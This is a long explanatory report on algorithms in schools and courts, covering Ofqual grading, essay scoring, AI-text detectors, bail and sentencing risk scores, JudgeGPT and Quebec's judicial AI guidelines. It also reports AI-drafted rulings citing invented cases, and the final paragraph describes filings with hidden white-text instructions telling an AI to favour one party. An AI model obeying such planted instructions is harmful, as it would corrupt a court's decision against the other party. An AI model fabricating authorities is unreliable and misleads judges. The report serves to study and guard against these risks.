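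She would have done better in a tiny class, because Ofqual relied more on teachers where numbers were small. A few past pupils' results are a poor guide to how the next pupils will do. Ofqual measured class size by taking the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number, of this year's entry and the total for earlier years. Below 5, pupils got their teacher's grade, and between 5 and 15 their grade combined the teacher's judgement with the statistical model. A school with three pupils taking Latin this year and nine in the previous three years scores 4.5, so its pupils would get their teacher's grades.

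This was statistically sensible, but it meant that generous predictions were kept mainly in small classes, which are more common in private schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, 2.0 points in comprehensives and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. These shares also change in normal years, but in 2019 no type of school gained more than 0.8 points.

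The algorithm lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%. Pupils got their results on 13 August. Thousands lost their first-choice university place, and many protested. Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and suspended them within hours. On 17 August the government abandoned the algorithm. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

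### Judging one pupil by the others

The algorithm's main fault was using a group's results to decide what one person deserved. The arithmetic worked as Ofqual intended, and nobody has shown that the school records were wrong, but the girl in the physics class couldn't change how other people at her school had done in physics two years earlier. A judge would make the same mistake by giving a burglar five years because burglars from his town usually get five years.

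Defenders of the algorithm can reply that every prediction relies on groups. A teacher who thinks a pupil deserves an A* is also comparing her with pupils he remembers. The algorithm was probably right about this girl, since 64% of pupils with GCSEs like hers don't get an A*. But an exam would have given her the chance to show she was one of the other 36%. Under the algorithm, nothing she had done in physics could earn her the A*, and even her GCSE results counted only towards her class's allowance of grades.

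The objection is weaker when no direct evidence is possible. A defendant can't sit an exam to prove that he will come back to court, so a bail judge has to rely on how similar people have behaved. The objection is stronger at sentencing, where the punishment is partly for something the defendant has already done.

Ofqual checked its results for bias and found no evidence that the process had introduced any. It did this by comparing the gaps between groups, such as boys and girls or richer and poorer pupils, with those in earlier years. Such a check can't detect unfairness to a strong pupil in a weak school, because group averages don't show how individual pupils were treated.

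Ofqual also tested the method on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-levels, it predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But one grade is often enough to lose a university place. Teachers hadn't ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their exam results. Teachers' rankings contain mistakes, so the method was probably less accurate in 2020 than in the tests.

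The teachers' grades weren't clearly fairer than the algorithm's, and both were substitutes for marking pupils' exam answers. The teachers' grades favoured pupils whose teachers were optimistic, and they made 2020 results hard to compare with those of other years.

### Marking essays

Software that marks essays does at least read the pupil's own work. Researchers usually test it by comparing its marks with a human marker's, using a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

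kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks) ÷ (average squared difference with the marks paired at random)

Suppose a program agrees with the teacher on half the essays and is one mark out on the rest. The average squared difference is 0.5. If pairing their marks at random would give an average of 2.5, kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a difference of two marks counts four times as much as a difference of one. Test designers generally want a kappa of at least 0.70.

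Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies of language models. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many values were below 0.70. Even within one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Models tended to do better with a detailed marking scheme and sample essays. Most studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so today's models may well agree with teachers more closely. Only three studies covered primary school children.

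Agreement with a teacher isn't the same as accuracy. As Li and colleagues point out, human markers also disagree with one another, so a low kappa may reflect poor human marking. A high kappa can also mislead. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) reports that for one essay question, personal details such as whether a pupil was still learning English predicted the human scores with a kappa of 0.81. A program could therefore pass the usual test on that question using those details alone. The markers weren't necessarily prejudiced, since pupils who are still learning English may write weaker essays in it. But, as with the A-levels, a program that learns from such scores could mark down a fluent learner because of how other learners scored.

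The best recent evidence on language background is Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026). Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open Google model, on 480 essays and had it mark 12,100 others from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 first languages. The model put 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the official markers did, with a kappa of 0.702, just above the usual standard.

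Within each band, though, the model gave higher marks to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones. Gayed found that the mix of essays used in training didn't explain this. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in the writing, because the three bands are broad. If the writers with European first languages were better on average, they might also be better within the medium band. A finer set of human marks would show how much of the gap is the model's error.

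None of this shows that teachers mark more fairly than software. A teacher may also prefer the style of writers whose language resembles her own, and she may mark the last essay in the pile differently from the first. Researchers could compare the two by having several experts mark each essay without knowing who wrote it, then checking whether the program or a single teacher came closer to the experts' average. A school that used one program for everyone would also need to check for errors like the one Gayed found.

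### Accusing students of using AI

Teachers now also have to judge whether a student wrote the essay. AI-writing detectors estimate whether a text came from a language model. An accusation of cheating is more like a criminal charge than a low mark is, because an innocent student has to defend himself.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays written by people. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, reports that the detectors were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders but wrongly flagged as AI-generated more than half of the essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

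The likely reason was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Text from a language model tends to be predictable, and so does writing by someone with a small vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so using AI could make a student look more honest. The detectors also missed many essays that ChatGPT had written and then revised in more literary language. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

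The best detectors now do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays from before ChatGPT, when hardly any applicant could have used AI. Both had very low false positive rates. But GPTZero's rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less certain results and counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use. The rates were also higher per applicant, because each applicant submits several essays and any one can be falsely flagged.

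Other detectors remain poor. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so a school that buys a detector without checking which one may get one that often flags students' own work as AI-written. Editing made some detectors more likely to flag a text and others less likely, which suggests that they react partly to polished style and not just to who wrote the text. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, an editing company.

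Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose 10,000 students each submit one essay, and a detector flags 80% of the AI-written essays and 2% of the human-written ones.

| | 10% of essays AI-written | 2% of essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Honest students | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Honest students flagged | 180 | 196 |
| Cheats flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Share of flagged students who are honest | 18% | 55% |

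The detector is equally good in both columns, but most of the students it flags in the second column are innocent. A teacher who takes a flag to mean "98% certain" has confused the false positive rate with precision, the share of flagged students who cheated.

Repeated checks raise an honest student's risk of being falsely flagged. If 2% of honest essays are falsely flagged and the errors are independent, a student who hands in 20 essays a year has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors probably depend on how a student writes, so fewer students would get false flags, but some would get several. Their teachers might then mistake repeats of the same error for proof of cheating.

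False accusations of AI use are partly the fault of the detectors, some of which are much better than others. They also come from treating a style that is common in AI text as evidence against one student. Plagiarism software can show the page a student copied, but an AI detector gives only a verdict and a probability, which neither the teacher nor the student can check. A teacher's suspicion is not much better as proof, since *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic students' writing for AI text. Teachers can instead ask to see earlier drafts or talk to the student about the essay's argument.

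### Predicting who will drop out

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its schools a risk score for every pupil in the middle grades. The Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate whether the pupil would graduate from high school on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. A high score was meant to bring the pupil help, such as tutoring or counselling, whereas a high score in a bail court can lead to the defendant being jailed.

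In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 eighth-graders, whose risk scores predicted on-time graduation well. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The AUC was 0.80, above the range that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report for pretrial tools.

The scores had a flaw that could have misdirected help. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the average predicted chance was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for non-white pupils. A counsellor who started with the pupils rated most at risk would have reached the white pupils first, although both groups needed help equally. Perdomo and colleagues think the state could have corrected this flaw with existing methods.

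Researchers tested whether the high-risk label helped by using a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 2 points lower to 12 points higher, so it may have had no effect. One possible reason, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is that the state never prescribed what schools should do for high-risk pupils or systematically recorded what they did.

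Some critics think it harms pupils to be labelled at high risk of dropping out. In The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, objected that "you're already labeling them". *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is. The Wisconsin results give little sign that the label itself made pupils less likely to graduate, but they can't show how it made pupils feel.

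Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all their data, including data on individual pupils, and another only on data about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. They argue that extra help would do about as much good in either group, because both contain many pupils who might not graduate.

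Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so the individual model would find roughly 500 more future non-graduates a year than school data would. School data also don't identify struggling pupils in successful schools. But they are cheaper to collect and can guide help for a whole school, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts.

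School averages were unfair to the girl in the physics class, but they may be a good way to decide where Wisconsin should spend money. A grade is a judgement of one person, and it affects her later education and work. Giving a struggling school extra teachers doesn't require judging any particular pupil, and those who would have graduated anyway lose nothing by it.

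## Does a human decision-maker correct the machine?

Official policy in courts and schools mostly lets the machine advise while a person decides. The case for this arrangement is that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. A program scores the same record the same way every time, while a judge may be harsher on one day than on the next. But the judge can notice something that isn't in the record, such as a defendant's employer coming to court to vouch for him, and decide how much it should count. In the ideal that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judge and program correct each other's blind spots. The person who decides also answers for the result, so a defendant or a pupil's parents know whom to ask for reasons.

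If judges reliably corrected a program's mistakes, a judge with a program would do better than either alone. But the judge might follow the program when it is wrong and override it when it is right, and the combination could then do worse than the program alone.

### The trial in Dane County

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 bail hearings from the trial. The judge could release the arrested person on a signature bond, which costs nothing upfront, or set cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw the person's PSA scores and the recommendation based on them. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with the judge's decision even when the judge hadn't seen it.

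| | Score hidden (943 hearings) | Score shown (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both for signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and score both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge for signature bond, score for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge for cash bail, score for signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the score about 70% of the time without seeing it and about 75% of the time after seeing it, so it had some influence. It changed which defendants had to pay bail more than it changed how many did, since the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of hearings with or without the score. Following the score every time would have meant cash bail in about 36% of hearings.

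The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the score than without it. A decision counted as a mistake if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, but random assignment meant that the groups with and without the score contained about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If the judge gave a signature bond to one more of these people per hundred hearings when the score was visible, the judge must also have set needless cash bail for one fewer. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in mistakes between the two groups without knowing the total in either.

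The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the score alone. It would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants, with no clear sign of preventing more crimes or missed court dates. Whether following the score would be worse overall depends on how one weighs needless cash bail against releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court. For violent crime, the data favour the judge even if such a release is counted as nearly three times as bad as needless cash bail. Many people would count it as much worse than that, and then the data don't show which is better. The data didn't favour the score at any weighting the researchers tried.

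Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3, on its own. It too set needless cash bail more often than the judge, and it made more mistakes overall. Llama 3 dates from April 2024 and is far weaker than current models. The researchers gave it only the facts that go into the PSA, so it couldn't read a police report or hear the defendant's lawyer. The result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file.

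The trial also took place in only one county, and these interim results cover about 40% of the cases. The judge could probably see most of the PSA's inputs, such as the defendant's age and record, in the ordinary case papers. A score built from different information, or one that predicted better, might have helped more.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts have used risk scores for much longer. In the early 2000s the state added them to its sentencing guidelines, which then recommended an alternative to prison or jail for people convicted of non-violent felonies who scored low, and allowed judges to impose longer sentences on sex offenders who scored high. Judges could depart from the recommendations in either case.

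*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores affected sentences. Non-violent offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

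Total imprisonment for non-violent offenders didn't change. Judges had apparently shifted some of it from people with low scores to people with high ones. If the people sent to prison were now more dangerous, crime should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was that judges were lenient towards the young. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so young defendants get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. After courts began using the scores, the chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, and it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences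 for the young.

By the standard of reoffending alone, the judges wasted much of the scores' value. But a 19-year-old may be more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old and still be less to blame, and the score measures only the likelihood of reoffending. Here the judges weighed something the program leaves out, as supporters of the middle position want them to. However, they were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, and racial gaps grew in the courts where the scores had most influence.

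Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports seemingly more positive results from a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Low-risk offenders got much less jail time when judges used the scores, though judges also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The two studies may not conflict, because the reduction in jail time for low-risk offenders could be offset by about as much extra time for high-risk offenders.

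Some judges had simpler reasons for ignoring the scores. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy organisation, some said nobody had trained them to use the tool, and others said their area had no alternative programmes, such as drug treatment, for low-risk offenders.

### Sharing the blame

In Virginia, the risk scores for sex offenders could only justify longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame. A judge who releases a man who then commits a rape may face public anger, while hardly anyone notices a harmless man who stays in prison too long. The judge can defend a shorter sentence by pointing to the official tool's low score.

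The economist Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation from an algorithm with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, a recommendation for leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks recommendations may work partly by making mistakes less damaging to the judge.

This complicates the claim that the person answers for the result. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame, the judge has less reason to check it. Sharing the blame may still do good where fear of criticism was keeping harmless people in jail, but it would do harm if a high score made the judge equally comfortable locking someone up without looking further.

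### Which judges improve on the algorithm

An average can hide large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime, so they were not supposed to release riskier people out of mercy.

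The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 14 of those would miss court or be rearrested, the judge's overrides have made the results worse. The algorithm's 80 include some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved by looking at similar defendants whom other judges released.

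About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the share of released people who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. But the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The two groups of judges had similar experience and politics, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will return to court. They became more likely to jail low-risk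 people after a hearing for a different defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

This is the best evidence that a person can add something to a risk score, but the study covered only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so the better group has about six members. The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often, so some of their success may have come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from predicting who would.

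The finding seems to contradict the Dane County result, where the judge did better than the score, perhaps partly because the researchers asked different questions. In Dane County the score did worse mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed to remove differences in strictness, so they measured only how well the judges and the algorithm chose which defendants to release. The tools and the judges also differed.

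Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides will suit every judge. Letting some judges override more freely than others, based on their past results, would be hard to reconcile with judicial independence, and two defendants with the same record could again be treated differently because of who heard the case. Training the weaker judges to consider what the better ones consider seems a safer first step.

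### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

A language model can draft a whole ruling for a judge, rather than just provide a risk score. The largest test of what judges do with such a model comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's judiciary and tested it with 1,559 judges from 118 trial courts. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old. For each question, JudgeGPT searched about 129,000 rulings and statutes, gave the model the ten most relevant passages, and cited them in footnotes so that the judge could check them.

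The researchers randomly assigned judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 got JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on using it, including how to spot invented citations. Another 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 got only the general course. Training in JudgeGPT greatly increased its use. Judges who received it each logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 messages, compared with about 10 logins and 25 messages for those who got JudgeGPT with the general course.

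Districts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about 20% of a district's judges had the tool and the training, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case fell very slightly. In blind comparisons, another language model tended to choose the opinions that trained judges wrote after the course over their earlier ones. Its choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers' choices matched each other's.

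If the whole gain came from the trained judges, they must have resolved nearly a third more cases (6.3% divided by 20%), which is a lot for a tool they sent about five messages a week. The court records are kept by district, not by judge, so nobody can check directly whether the judges who used JudgeGPT were the ones who sped up. The records also cover only one year since the training began. Judges volunteered for the programme, and districts with many volunteers might have been improving anyway, although the researchers found no sign of this in earlier years.

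Appeals are a poor measure of quality too. A farmer who loses his land because the judge misread a deed may not appeal if he can't afford a lawyer, or if the ruling is so well written that it convinces him. A better measure would be how often higher courts reverse the rulings, but Mehmood and colleagues expect it will be several years before that data is available. The reported fall in appeals was also too small and uncertain to show an improvement.

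In nearly 60% of their messages, the judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the point and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the judging, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little guidance. Training moved judges towards editing and summarising, and away from open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to check.

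The trial is fairly good evidence that a language model can help overloaded judges work faster. It doesn't show whether judges catch the model's mistakes, because the researchers didn't measure how often JudgeGPT was wrong or how often a judge noticed.

### Two scores for the same applicant

The closest test in education is an experiment in college admissions, described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). It took place at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in one round of its 2021–22 admissions. Beside each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 showing how likely the university would have been to admit a similar applicant in the past. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two.

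The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants. An applicant might get a 7 from one and a 5 from the other. The researchers chose at random which score the officers saw. If officers were simply following the score, applicants whose higher score was shown should have done much better.

Seeing the higher score raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues can rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

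The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have relied on it while discounting small differences. The experiment can't show which. It also couldn't reveal a mistake that both models had learned from past decisions, such as undervaluing applicants from rural schools.

### Too much trust or too little

The evidence on risk scores points more towards judges ignoring them than relying on them too much, which is the automation bias that critics of human oversight often worry about. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of such over-reliance among judges. In one laboratory study they review, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A review of 22 studies outside the laboratory found small reductions in jailing and reoffending after courts introduced risk scores, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

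People in other jobs sometimes correct an algorithm. Lee and colleagues cite a study of staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, but the staff's decisions narrowed it to 9%. In a similar study, child welfare staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. At Georgia State University, advisers seemed to draw on information the algorithm didn't have in about two thirds of their interventions with students.

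Other studies they cite are less encouraging. In one, people monitoring an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. In Kentucky, judges replaced the recommended bail conditions with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Findings about risk scores may not apply to language models. A judge given a risk score of 5 out of 6 still has to work out what to do and why. A language model can draft both the decision and the reasons, and a tired judge may find it easier to sign the draft than to write their own.

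### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a critic of government algorithms, doubts that requiring a human to make the final decision does much good. He points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that many laws let governments use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. If people can't oversee it well, the condition protects nobody. It may even do harm, because officials and the public stop asking whether the algorithm is good enough once they know a person makes the final decision.

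Suppose a county wants to buy a bail score that wrongly flags many harmless people. The county would have to defend the score if it decided bail on its own, but if judges make the final decision, the county can say they are free to disagree with it. If a judge then jails a harmless man after seeing his high score, the vendor can blame the judge and the judge can point to the score, so the man may find that nobody accepts responsibility.

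Defenders of oversight can reply that a weak check is better than none. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the score in about a quarter of the hearings where it was visible, and defendants were better off than if the court had followed the score automatically. But the judge did about as well without the score, so this answers Green only if the county would otherwise have automated the decision.

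Green's argument is also compatible with using tools that pass a proper test. Officials could first run a trial like Dane County's and adopt a tool only if people did better with it than without it. Green is right that nobody should assume the result. But his critique applies to untested assurances about oversight, and the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study show that some people can provide effective oversight.

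A further difficulty for the middle position is that judges can correct a program only by overriding it, which reduces the consistency it brings. Combining human judgement with a program is worthwhile only if people override it in the right cases, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not.

### What a real review requires

A reviewer first needs enough time to disagree, because rejecting a draft may mean rereading a long file, while approving it takes seconds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, so a court that gives judges a drafting tool and then doubles their caseload should expect them to check less. The tutors who supervised LearnLM changed about a quarter of its messages, but they checked one short message at a time, a much easier task than a judge faces with a forty-page draft and ten minutes to check it.

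The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the machine. A judge who reads only the program's summary can't notice what it left out. The judges who outperformed the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done so by using relevant facts that it lacked. Courts could ask judges to write down a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, and teachers could mark a sample of essays before seeing the software's marks. This would take time, but it would show how often people change their decisions after seeing the machine's output and whether the changes are for the better.

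Decision-makers also need authority they can use in practice, not just a formal right to override. The Virginia judges who had no treatment programme to send people to were formally free to follow the recommendation but could not actually do so. A teacher who must write a two-page justification every time she changes the software's grade will probably change few grades. Requiring some explanation is reasonable, but explaining agreement should take about as much work as explaining disagreement.

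Feedback is the condition courts are least able to meet, because bail judges seldom learn whether their forecasts were right. Courts already record missed court dates, and could use them to send each judge a yearly comparison of their overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. Where language models draft rulings, courts could occasionally insert a draft with a known error, such as an invented witness, and count how many judges catch it before the ruling is issued. Schools could do the same with a few deliberately mismarked essays.

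## Rules and limits for AI in courts

### Rulings that cited invented cases

A South African father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench, ruled that they should stay where they were while he tried to appeal. In July 2026, three judges of the High Court in Johannesburg reviewed this ruling in *FJL v TGO*. By then the father's lawyers had found 11 discrepancies in it. Some real cases had the wrong citation, some quotations joined passages from different cases, and the acting judge had cited a nonexistent case five times. A law librarian confirmed the errors, according to *The right to a human judge*, an article by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel.

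Judge Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the nonexistent case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She still stated the principle that a judgment must reflect "the Judge's considered view". She wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court if she had been able to conclude that a machine was "the true decision maker". Her remarks don't bind later courts, because the outcome didn't depend on them. All three judges agreed that the children should stay at their school for the time being (Milo, 2026, *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*). Opperman referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which can investigate the acting judge for misconduct.

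An invented case can lead to a wrong result, though here the result stood on appeal. It also suggests that the person appointed to decide may not have made the decision, which is a harm even when the result is right.

A Quebec court had acted on this second harm three months earlier. An adult care company claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health agency, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim because it came too late. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Quebec explains that Quebec judges can't correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, and that even a "legally tenuous" award normally stands. But he set this award aside because it relied on cases and legal scholarship that don't exist. People who choose an arbitrator, he reasoned, are entitled to expect that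 arbitrator to make the decision (quoted on the blog Administrative Law Matters). According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, the ground for annulment was that relying on invented authorities had undermined the process, not the use of AI in itself.

In another Quebec case, about commercial fraud, the defendants are appealing a judgment of more than $120 million that they say cites invented decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, according to *Where's the source for this?*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine *National*.

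In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew flawed orders and acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft them. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that one judge had attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions as denied when a court had granted them.

A litigant in Nevada went further and sued a state judge, alleging that she had relied "wholly" on AI to decide his case. A federal court dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026. It held that judicial immunity protects the judge from paying damages even if the allegation is true, because issuing a ruling is a normal part of a judge's work. Volokh points out on Reason magazine's website that the litigant can still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint. The decision doesn't conflict with Opperman's view, because a ruling can be invalid even if the judge doesn't owe damages.

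In South Africa and Quebec, the losing side complained of invented authorities. Such errors are easy to prove because readers can check whether a cited case exists. But a judge who adopts a model's reasoning along with real citations leaves no such evidence. As models hallucinate less, there will be fewer wrong rulings, but it will also be harder to discover that a judge let a model decide.

### Warnings about risk scores

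Courts were setting conditions on the use of software before they had language models. After a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS software rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the formula, which its developer treated as a trade secret, and that a score based on groups of offenders denied him an individual sentence.

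In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required a written warning in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning has to tell the judge that:

- the company has kept the weighting of the factors secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies question whether the tool rates minority offenders too high
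- nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population
- its makers didn't design it for sentencing.

The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and told them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Yet it let them use the score to choose which offenders to divert from prison, which is nearly the same as deciding whom to imprison.

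The warning is meant to stop judges from trusting a score too much. Although anyone can check whether a report includes it, nobody can check whether the judge took any notice. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have given the same sentence without the score, but nobody can test that. The Harvard Law Review criticised the warning in 2017 because it leaves out how serious each problem is, and most judges can't work this out for themselves. In research on risk scores since then, judges seem to ignore scores more often than they over-rely on them, so a general warning could make them disregard a good score as readily as a bad one.

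### Quebec's limits on tasks

In September 2026, Quebec's four levels of court issued joint guidelines on judges' use of language models and similar tools (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026). Under the guidelines, judges should not use AI to reason about the law, interpret disputed facts, assess a witness's credibility, determine the outcome or write the reasons. They may cautiously consider using it to correct or translate text, draw up a chronology, summarise testimony and find information in a specific document.

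CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that judges may have AI correct text they have already written. But the Cour supérieure du Québec's French text, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, excludes draft judgments, so a judge can have AI correct the grammar of a speech but not of a ruling.

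Suppose a doctor testifies for three hours in a custody case. The judge may ask an AI for a summary of what the doctor said and in what order. She should not ask it which parts matter or whether the doctor was telling the truth. The courts call the first kind of selection descriptive and the second normative, and reserve the second for the judge.

This distinction is hard to maintain, because a one-page summary of three hours of testimony has to leave most of it out, and the tool selects what to omit. Leaving out a doctor's remark that the child seemed afraid of one parent amounts to a judgement that the remark is unimportant. The guidelines therefore require the judge to check everything against her notes, the recording or the transcript, though the courts admit that this can cancel out the time saved.

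The guidelines also advise judges not to give a tool their draft judgments, notes on a current case or anything the law protects. An optional checklist at the end acknowledges that these categories cover nearly all material connected with a judge's deliberations. The permission is therefore narrower than it looks, and the custody judge could hardly get her summary without breaking this advice.

A party may also file a document containing hidden instructions that tell the AI to favour that party, for example in white text on a white background. The guidelines therefore tell judges to check the content, source and format of such documents before giving them to an AI tool.

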